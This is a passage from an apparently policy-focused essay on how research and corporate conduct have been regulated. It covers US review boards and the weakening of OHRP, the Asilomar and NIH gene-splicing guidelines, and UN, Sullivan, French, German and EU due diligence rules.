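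A single serious case can take up much of the office's time. In 2021 it learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. It then found broader failures in how the institute's board reviewed research, and halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. Lisa Buchanan, who headed the office's compliance division at the time, said the investigation took 60–70% of the division's time, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

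The office has since lost much of its capacity. HHS ended its outside advisory committee on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after only six months. According to Puresource News, the office has 10 staff left, less than half the number in February 2025, and its advisers recommended at least 42 when it opened in 2000. Puresource News also reports that the office has not visited the psychiatric institute, although a December 2024 agreement required a site visit within a year. An HHS spokeswoman said the office "remains fully engaged and capable".

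A university that ignored the duty to get a board's approval would still be breaking the law and risking its grants. But the government is now less likely to notice a board that approves nearly everything after a few minutes' discussion, and compulsory review depends on somebody being able to tell such a board from a careful one.

### What researchers have measured

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented what 20 panels at ten large medical institutions discussed in 104 reviews. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce it. These are the first two criteria a board must apply. Some members may have considered them before the meeting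 and seen nothing to discuss, so the lack of discussion does not prove that the panels neglected them. Still, the panels seem to have spent more effort on consent forms than on the risks of the studies.

Other researchers have compared how different boards handle the same study. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) needed approval at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics for one observational study, which they had designed to qualify for expedited review. One site exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The review process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Some variation is reasonable because patients and state laws differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain why one site exempted the study and another rejected it as too risky. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* attributes such inconsistencies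 to unclear guidelines and institutions' fear of liability.

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) systematically searched the medical literature for empirical studies of American boards and found 43. The studies examined who sat on boards, how long reviews took, what they cost, and how much decisions varied. They offered very little evidence on whether review protected participants, which is its purpose. In 2023, GAO reported that OHRP and the FDA had still not assessed how effective boards were. Nine of the 11 boards in GAO's sample collected data on their own performance, mostly on measures such as the number of reviews, turnaround time and customer satisfaction, and one surveyed study participants.

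GAO recommended that the agencies find ways to measure effectiveness, and HHS agreed. The advisory committee spent a large part of its March 2023 meeting on this recommendation, according to PRIM&R (2023), a professional body for people who work in research ethics. HHS closed the committee two years later.

Bad approvals are hard to count partly because experts can disagree about whether a board failed even when they know how the study turned out. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT assigned premature babies at 22 sites to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within the accepted range. The babies on less oxygen had less eye disease but died significantly more often, and paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the consent form at the lead site had not properly warned parents of the risks. Many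 prominent researchers and ethicists replied that the trial had been ethical and that nobody could have known which level was safer.

### The case against boards

The historian Zachary Schrag and the law professor Carl Schneider think the system has spread too far, and Schneider would abolish it. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), Schrag argues that officials designed review for medical experiments, then applied it to interviews, surveys and observation without consulting many social scientists or finding much evidence of harm. The principles fit such work badly because a historian who interviews a former minister may properly publish something that damages the minister's reputation, whereas a doctor should not harm a patient.

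Schneider's *The Censor's Hand* (2015) applies a cost-benefit test to the whole system, including medicine. He argues that research seldom harms people more than ordinary care does, and that boards are poor at picking out the dangerous studies. Their standards are vague, they meet in private, and they do not build up precedents, so they have few ways to learn from mistakes. The Tuskegee panel had made a similar complaint in 1973, but wanted a national board to fix it. Schneider also argues that people die waiting for treatments that review has delayed.

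In 2011, Schneider and the physician Simon Whitney proposed estimating those deaths by multiplying the lives a new treatment saves each year by the length of the delay. If a treatment saves 1,200 lives a year, each month of delay means 100 more deaths. This assumes that the treatment works and that a month lost at the start of a study delays patients' access by a month. Most experimental treatments don't work, so the calculation has to cover all the studies a board delays, including those of useless or harmful treatments.

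Delays vary by board. GAO cites a 2019 study of 263 boards in which full review took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 at university ones. In GAO's own small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach final approval and two affiliated ones took about 18 weeks.

A programme in Michigan in the mid-2000s is an example of review spreading into low-risk work. Intensive care units used a short checklist, with items such as washing hands, to prevent catheter infections, and infections fell sharply. In 2007, OHRP decided that the project was research and needed proper board review because the organisers were also studying the results. Data collection stopped until the office relented in early 2008. The research would have posed no extra danger to patients, since the checklist consisted of precautions doctors already knew they should take.

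### Defenders' replies, and how far they go

Defenders of review accept some of this criticism. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule exempted more low-risk research and removed annual review for many minimal-risk studies. It also stated that oral history and journalism do not count as research under the rule, which addressed much of Schrag's complaint. Most federally funded studies with several American sites must now use a single board, so a project like Green's would no longer need 43 approvals.

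The government may go further. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes more exemptions and quicker approval of trivial protocol changes, though HHS had not published a proposed rule when *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) criticised the idea in September 2026. In June 2026 HHS also announced a plan to speed up clinical trials, partly because China now registers more trials than the United States. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026), the plan would advance a rule, first proposed in 2022, to require a single board for FDA-regulated trials with several sites.

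Defenders say proof is lacking because prevented harm leaves no record. A researcher who expects a board to read her protocol may drop a reckless procedure before submitting it, so the number of rejections understates what boards achieve. GAO adds that boards work alongside funders, sponsors, federal agencies and researchers, which makes it hard to credit or blame the board alone for what happens to participants. Some defenders also value review for reasons other than injury rates. They think that because experiments expose some people to risk for the benefit of others, someone without a stake in the result should agree to this first.

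The point about deterrence is sound, but it could be used to defend any system of review, even a useless one. Schneider relies on low injury rates, but these come mostly from research that boards had already reviewed, so they cannot show what would happen without review. The closest comparison is the period before 1966, from which Beecher easily found 22 disturbing studies. But malpractice law, medical training and drug regulation have all changed since then, and any of these changes could explain an improvement.

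Compulsory review has clearly changed what researchers do. About 1,800 American organisations run boards, investigators rewrite consent forms because boards tell them to, and the government has stopped research at some of the country's leading institutions. Nobody has shown that fewer participants are hurt as a result, or that the benefit is worth the delay. Researchers could investigate this for low-risk studies by randomly assigning similar protocols to lighter or fuller review, then asking participants what they had understood and whether anything had gone wrong. The experiment would provide little evidence about serious injuries because they are so rare in these studies. It would be hard to repeat with dangerous drug trials, since few people would volunteer for one that had been randomly exempted from review.

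## Gene-splicing research: rules for grant holders and no general law

In 1966 the Public Health Service set a condition on grants for experiments on people, which became law after Tuskegee. In 1976 NIH regulated gene splicing the same way, by attaching rules to its grants. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills over the next two years, several of which would have extended the rules to everyone, but none passed. Both cases involved the same agency, similar local committees and the same threat of losing grants. The most obvious difference is that gene splicing had not hurt anybody.

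### A pause before any accident

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies it and may produce the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that step.

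By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

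Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter. Many protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was in some ways easy to observe because it lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and had the support of several leaders of the field.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

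About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and few had worked with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they had too little.

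On the third evening, lawyers explained who might be liable if something went wrong, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor could get the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own plan. The organisers wrote one overnight. The next day, the participants agreed that most work could resume with safeguards matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter.

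A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and spent most of the year turning it into guidelines. Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975, then held a public hearing that the law did not require, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. He did not wait for a study of their environmental impact because, as he explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the Asilomar agreements were already "losing their hold on the scientists" and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. Almost the whole profession had supported the voluntary commitment, but it was weakening after little more than a year.

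### How the rules worked

The guidelines matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required little more than trained staff, good laboratory practice and decontaminated waste, while the highest, P4, required airlocks, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, and a shower room. A separate scale rated biological containment by how poorly the engineered organism would survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments, such as releasing an engineered organism into the environment, were prohibited without a special exception.

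Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review its researchers' experiments. By 1980 the committee needed at least five members, and at least a fifth had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Under the 1976 rules, no permitted experiment could start until both the local committee and an NIH office had reviewed it. A national committee, the RAC, advised NIH's director on containment levels and unusual cases. OTA reports that one applicant failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A RAC member happened to know this, and the RAC turned the application down.

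If a researcher broke the rules, NIH could cut off money for the project or for every project at the institution. Other federal agencies soon required the same precautions of the researchers they funded. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients abroad for an inherited blood disorder. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters writes in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that NIH imposed penalties on Cline's existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years.

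OTA knew of three violations by 1981, none of which had endangered anyone. There may well have been more. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 saw sloppy procedures and wrote that among the younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

### What companies did

Companies that took no NIH money had no grant to lose, and the leading AI companies do not depend on research grants either. In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in principle to make the rules compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but Joseph Califano, the health secretary, decided to continue with a voluntary scheme. NIH added this scheme to the guidelines in January 1980. Under it, a company could set up its own biosafety committee, register its projects, and ask NIH to approve production in volumes above ten litres.

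Companies seem to have cooperated. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals for review, according to Walters, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most industries had decided to comply. OTA found no evidence that any company had not, but there was little checking. NIH had inspected at least one plant, and from September 1980 it left each company's own committee to judge whether the company's facilities met the standard. A company that failed would have faced no penalty. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the RAC was giving its approval without having any authority.

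Companies had their own reasons to follow the rules. If an escaped organism injured someone, a court would probably have treated a breach of the guidelines as negligence. Drug manufacturers already took similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination, so the extra cost was small. The government also offered faster handling of patent applications to companies that certified even partial compliance, according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Companies also wanted to avoid a federal law, but OTA worried that this incentive would fade because firms that entered the business later would not remember when legislation had seemed inevitable.

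### Cambridge makes its own law

A city can regulate research it does not fund. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop recombinant DNA work at Harvard, warning that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended their experiments in P3, the second-strictest category, at the city council's request while an eight-member citizens' board studied the question. On 7 February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

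The Cambridge ordinance applied to everyone doing such research in the city, regardless of who funded it. Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring private laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, and a few other towns took similar steps. Maryland and New York passed the most comprehensive state laws. So nothing in the technology or in American law prevented a legislature from closing the gap in the federal rules.

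### Why Congress did not act

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law covered all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new one. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April and then rewrote it. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that Kennedy's version would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes the milder House bill as a two-year interim measure that would have applied NIH's safety requirements to private as well as public work. Both bills passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

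Scientists lobbied hard against the bills to regulate gene-splicing research. Fredrickson had invited leading researchers to NIH in February 1977 to read passages from the first bills, including the heavy penalties, and he says legislators' enthusiasm cooled steadily once scientists began appealing to Congress. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for voluntary restraint, also lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York State, which the governor vetoed that summer, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

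Universities were more divided over whether federal law should override state and local laws. Many researchers feared a patchwork of local rules more than a single national standard. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard supported the House bill until an amendment weakened its language on federal standards. Xconomy also blames animosity between two House chairmen, one heading the full committee and the other the subcommittee drafting the bill.

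Meanwhile, the danger had come to look smaller. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain used in about 80% of experiments. They concluded that splicing was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Fredrickson regretted that the original guidelines had not drawn on more experts in infection, who could have made this point earlier.

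The quarrel between the chairmen may explain why the House bill died, but it does not explain why Congress ignored a much weaker bill in 1980, which would only have required people outside the NIH rules to notify the government of their work. By then the research had gone on for several years without a known accident, so legislators had little reason to spend time on the bill.

### Rules that could shrink

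NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978. By 1981 researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% needed no federal registration or review. That July NIH exempted work with *E. coli* K-12 from the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that relaxed the rules but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. By the time of a 1985 conference that the National Academies describe, almost all experiments were exempt. The guidelines remained in place, and the text in the Federal Register (1994) still had a separate section on voluntary compliance.

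The safety record and the evidence on K-12 were good reasons to relax the rules for ordinary experiments. They were weaker evidence about the experiments that the guidelines had prohibited or confined to special laboratories, since scientists had done few of those. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the science by at most two or three years.

The case is a useful test because it had a funding condition and a profession willing to accept limits, but no victims. Those two conditions were enough to produce binding rules for grant holders, but not a general law. A scandal like Tuskegee would probably not have produced one either, since the National Research Act, which followed Tuskegee, also left out privately funded research. Tuskegee does seem to have made the review-board rules more permanent. NIH could shrink its gene-splicing rules by publishing a notice and taking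 advice, whereas only Congress could remove the duty to have a review board.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because there were no victims partly because the risk was low. If splicing had been as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, there might have been both an accident and a law. The companies' cooperation may also have been a case of forestalling, in which an industry's voluntary action makes a binding rule less likely, but the bills were already failing before NIH had a formal scheme for companies to join.

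### Who got to decide

*Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, asked in an open letter to the conference for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised how the organisers had chosen participants and limited the discussion. He suggested that the organisers could have sought help from environmental and occupational health organisations, but admitted that they might then have lost control of the issue.

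A narrow invitation list also affected which dangers came up. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, would have improved the discussion of deliberate misuse had he attended.

Walters replies that critics of the meeting overlook what followed. The RAC met in public and published its records, and in December 1978 it gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. Scientists had also raised the alarm themselves before anyone was hurt, and without them the public would have had nothing to debate.

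This is a fair defence of the scientists' motives and of the later process, but it is less convincing about the first rules. A committee with only one nonscientist wrote them, on the assumption that the research should go ahead. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg later recalled a fear that public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The best evidence on whether that fear was justified comes from Cambridge, where the mayor wanted a ban. The citizens' board could have recommended one, but the research resumed under rules only slightly stricter than the scientists' own.

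## Codes of conduct for multinational companies, and the later due diligence laws

Cambridge could regulate every gene-splicing laboratory within its borders, whoever paid for the research. But no single legislature has authority over all of a multinational company, which may have its head office in New York, a subsidiary in Santiago and suppliers in several countries that badly want its business. Two attempts at the United Nations to write rules for such companies failed, in 1992 and 2004, while three voluntary instruments on similar subjects remain in use. Since 2017, some European governments have turned parts of these instruments into law without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

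### The United Nations code

The campaign for a UN code of conduct began after ITT, an American telecommunications company, interfered in Chile's politics. In 1972 President Salvador Allende complained to the UN General Assembly about the "corrupting action" of such companies. Many developing countries had recently become independent and wanted more control over foreign companies in their territory. In March 1976 a UN commission set up a working group to write the code. Sauvant, who worked in the UN office that supported the talks, describes them in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (2014).

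By 1982 the negotiators had agreed on two-thirds of the code's 71 provisions. The rest were difficult because rich and poor countries wanted the code for different purposes. Developing countries, where the companies invested, wanted rules for the companies. Rich countries, where nearly all the companies had their headquarters, wanted rules for the host governments, above all on compensation after a nationalisation. Each side wanted strong enforcement of the other side's obligations and weak enforcement of its own. (The Soviet bloc supported the developing countries but wanted to exempt its own state-owned firms.)

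The draft formally left open whether the code would be binding, with "should" and "shall" as alternatives, but Sauvant writes that the negotiators tacitly expected it to be voluntary. The United States feared that American courts might use even a voluntary code against companies. Rich countries also thought that a weak complaints procedure could gradually turn into a tribunal. In May 1990 the chairman, Miguel Marin-Bosch of Mexico, asked the Western delegations what wording they would accept on the remaining points and put it into his draft. The United States and Britain still rejected the draft because, as Marin-Bosch recalled their objection, the code "did not smell right".

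In March 1991 the US government instructed its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations" by approaching officials responsible for investment and avoiding those who dealt with the UN. The investment officials were likely to be sympathetic. After the debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982, many governments wanted foreign investment because, unlike a loan, it created no debt. In July 1992 Farooq Sobhan, Bangladesh's ambassador to the UN, held a last round of consultations and concluded that neither rich nor developing countries wanted to continue.

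A common code could in theory have eased host countries' fear of losing investment, since a company could not have escaped it by moving to another country. But a voluntary code offered little assurance that companies would be held to the same rules everywhere, and by then most governments wanted to look welcoming to investors.

Meanwhile, investors gained binding legal protections. Pairs of countries signed investment treaties, many of which let a company take a host government to international arbitration. Sauvant counts 131 such treaties in 1980 and 2,902 at the end of 2013, by which time investors had brought at least 568 cases under investment agreements. Rich countries thus got most of what they had wanted from the UN code without accepting any rules for companies.

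The treaties also show that governments were able to build enforcement across borders when enough of them wanted it. This weakens a common explanation for the code's failure, which is that nobody has authority over a whole supply chain. The obstacle is still real, because no single government can both regulate a retailer in Ohio and inspect a factory in Bangladesh.

### Friedman's argument and the draft norms of 2003

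The best-known case against corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. Friedman argued that managers work for the shareholders, and that a manager who pursues social aims at the expense of profit is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees. In his view, this amounts to imposing a tax and deciding how to use it, which is a job for elected governments. He concluded that managers should make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom.

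Friedman's essay became a standard reference for opponents of social obligations on companies, but its reasoning counts more heavily against voluntary commitments than against laws. Friedman objected to managers making public policy, and thought that people who wanted companies to do more about pollution, for example, should persuade their fellow voters. He did oppose a good deal of regulation, but on other grounds. His argument also depends on a government that can make and enforce rules, which the countries where multinationals buy their shirts or minerals often lack.

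The second attempt at the UN began with a sub-commission of human rights experts, which unanimously approved draft norms on the responsibilities of companies on 13 August 2003, according to China Labour Bulletin's *United Nations adopts resolution on the responsibilities of transnational corporations* (2003). *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (Weissbrodt and Kruger, 2003) presents the text as a restatement of legal principles that already applied to business, on subjects including labour, the environment, consumer protection and corruption. The draft went further than most codes by proposing that the UN monitor companies and that companies compensate people they had harmed.

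The unanimous vote had limited weight because the sub-commission's members were independent experts who could not commit any government. Business groups objected strongly. The International Organisation of Employers called the norms "a step in the wrong direction" that would damage the legitimate interests of private business and, as a result, every society's right to development. Kinley and Chambers, in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, describe the debate as sometimes intemperate and much concerned with the draft's legal standing. In April 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that it had not asked for the draft and that the draft had no legal standing.

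In 2014 the UN's Human Rights Council set up a working group to write a binding treaty for multinationals, but China, Britain and the European Union were still rejecting the text at the sixth round of talks in 2020, according to *Multinationals and human rights*.

### The voluntary instruments that lasted

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in June 1976, three months after the UN set up its working group. Sauvant writes that because rich countries had these guidelines, among other instruments, they felt no pressing need for a UN code. The guidelines may therefore have helped to prevent a binding code, though the negotiations would probably have ended anyway because developing countries changed their minds. Interest in the guidelines faded along with the pressure for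 a code, and they were nearly defunct in the 1990s before a revision in 2000 revived them. People can now complain about a company to a government office called a national contact point, which may mediate and publish its conclusions but cannot order the company to do anything.

Kofi Annan, then the UN's secretary-general, launched the Global Compact in 2000. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter supporting the compact's principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must then report its progress every year. The UN can expel members that fail to report, but it does not verify the reports.

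In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), the political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared the human rights and environmental performance of members and non-members of the UN Global Compact, among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. The title refers to companies that use the UN's blue logo to improve their image. Members improved only on the more superficial measures, and did worse than non-members on the measures that were fundamental and costly to improve. Companies choose whether to join, and one with a poor record may have more to gain from the logo, so the study is weak evidence that membership made companies behave worse. It is better evidence that membership did little good, at least in the United States.

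The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights came out of the failure of the 2003 norms. In 2005, Annan appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to find something that governments and companies could both accept. Ruggie abandoned the norms and wrote 31 principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed with no votes against in June 2011. Under the principles, governments have a duty to protect people from corporate abuses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

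Under the principles, companies should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means looking for harm that their own operations or their suppliers might cause, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. The principles created no new legal duties, which was probably much of the reason they succeeded. But legislators could later use their description of due diligence, which the main business organisations had already endorsed.

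### The Sullivan Principles

Congress turned one voluntary code into law but gave the law very little force. Leon Sullivan, a minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and urged the company to leave apartheid South Africa. On 1 March 1977 he launched a code for American companies that stayed. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code in South African workplaces, reports that about 350 American companies had direct operations there. Twelve signed at first, including Ford, IBM, Mobil and General Motors, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*.

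The six principles called for desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work, and training and promotion for Black employees. They left out Black trade unions, partly because business people objected. Sullivan added a seventh principle in 1984, and a year later signatories also had to work against the apartheid laws.

The code was administered more formally than most voluntary commitments. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) reports that signatories paid between $1,200 and $8,400 a year to fund the programme, and that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated each of them annually. Investors who wanted to put pressure on South Africa sold shares in companies that did not follow the principles, as Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* notes, so companies that stayed out risked losing investors. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa,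 The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984) complained that the voluntary code had become a "bureaucratic quagmire". It estimated that 146 companies had signed by 1983 and spent more than $78 million.

Companies signed Sullivan's code faster when legislation looked likely. In 1985 D. Reid Weedon, a senior vice president at Arthur D. Little, told the Los Angeles Times (*More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid*) that 20 to 25 companies had joined since the previous October, compared with nine the year before. He attributed the rise to "the pressure of all the bills introduced in Congress". President Reagan was trying to head off the same bills. According to a White House memo in the Reagan Library, a sanctions bill would have penalised companies for not implementing the principles, while Reagan's executive order required them only to adhere to the principles, for instance by signing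 Sullivan's code.

The order delayed legislation by Congress for about a year. On 2 October 1986 the Senate completed the override of Reagan's veto, and the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* became law. Any American company or citizen with more than 25 employees in South Africa now had to implement a code much like Sullivan's, including the right to form unions. The Act expressly ruled out any penalty for failing to do so, although an employer that ignored the code lost the government's help in marketing its exports abroad. False statements in a required report could bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000 or, if they were deliberate, a fine of up to $1 million. A company that deliberately broke one of the Act's bans, such as those on new investment and on loans to the South African government, could also be fined up to $1 million.

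In June 1987 Sullivan declared that the code had failed to end apartheid and called on American companies to leave. A council of 104 chief executives disagreed and promised to "carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. Congress repealed most of the sanctions in November 1993. According to the U.S. Code (2010), the duties under the code of conduct lasted until 8 June 1994, when the president certified that a freely elected government had taken office.

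This code was easier to put into law than the UN's for several reasons. It covered companies from one home country operating in one foreign country, so Congress didn't need anyone else's agreement. By 1986, apartheid had no respectable defenders in American politics, and a large protest movement wanted action. Nine years of Sullivan's programme had also shown that companies could operate under the rules. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* finds that the code did little by itself to threaten apartheid, though Black workers and their unions used it to gain leverage in disputes with their employers.

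### Laws in France and Germany

The European laws deal with the problem of authority over a supply chain as Congress did, by regulating the company at home. France can require a company in Paris to find out what happens in a factory in Dhaka, even though it has no power over the factory itself.

France passed the first general due diligence law in March 2017. The campaign for it gained strength after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. The collapse also led clothing brands to sign the Bangladesh Accord, a binding safety contract. The French law covers French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan." The plan must map the risks to people and the environment in the company's own operations and those of its established suppliers, and describe what the company will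 do about them.

Campaign groups and unions can ask a court to order a company to comply, and people a proper plan would have protected can sue for damages. Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million if someone was harmed, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the law defined the duty too vaguely to justify a punishment. In December 2023 a Paris court gave its first judgment on the content of a plan. It ordered La Poste, the postal company, to map its risks in more detail, but declined to dictate what measures the company should take.

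Germany tried voluntary action first. In 2016 the government asked companies to adopt the due diligence described in the Guiding Principles, and set a target that at least half of those with more than 500 employees should do so by 2020. Its 2020 survey found that only 13–17% did. The survey counted only companies that met all the main requirements, so others had presumably done part of the work. The governing parties had already agreed to legislate if the voluntary approach failed, and parliament passed a due diligence law in June 2021.

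The German law applied from 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. A federal agency enforces it. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies, and a serious offender can lose access to public contracts for up to three years. The law gives victims no new right to damages and requires companies to investigate indirect suppliers only when there are concrete signs of a problem.

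### The European directive and the cuts to it

The European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) in 2024, the same year as its AI Act. The directive requires each member state to pass a due diligence law and sets out what that law must contain. The European Commission proposed cuts to the directive in February 2025, seven months after it came into force and more than two years before any company would have had to comply.

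The EU made the cuts in two steps. A "stop-the-clock" directive in April 2025 postponed the first deadlines by a year while the institutions argued over the substance, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. The Council of the EU approved the main amendments on 24 February 2026, and they took effect on 18 March, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The table compares the original and amended versions of the due diligence directive with the two national laws.

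| | France (2017) | Germany (2021) | EU directive (2024) | EU directive after the cuts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies covered | 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | 1,000 employees in Germany | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | At least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
| Maximum fine | None, but a court can add penalties until the company complies | 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies | A ceiling of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | A ceiling of 3% |
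| Can victims claim damages under it? | Yes | No | Yes | Each country decides |
| When companies must comply | Since 2017 | Since 2023 | In stages from 2027 | From July 2029 |

The amended directive covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. INC's *EU* (2026), a notice from an international trade body for nut and dried fruit companies, gives the lower ceiling on fines and the 2029 date. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass their own laws.

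The loss of EU-wide liability may matter more than the lower fines, because regulators do not always have the staff or the will to investigate. Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains that some help for victims remains, such as the requirement that courts be able to order a company to hand over evidence. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that member states should let victims sue anyway, which the amended directive permits. The EU also dropped the requirement for companies to have a plan to align their business with climate goals.

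The official reason for the cuts was competitiveness. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) quotes a report that had called the related rules on sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU also faced American pressure. According to *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026), the EU promised in a 2025 trade deal that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. García Esteban adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need to comply. The Commission had proposed its cuts before the trade deal, so American pressure can't have started the retreat, though it may have prolonged it.

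The pressure has continued since the cuts. In August 2026 the American government was asking the EU to apply the directive only to European firms, as Abdulla reported in *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026) described the directive as a threat to the American economy and American sovereignty. American business is objecting to a law in its own export market much as Western governments once resisted a UN code that would have let host countries judge their companies.

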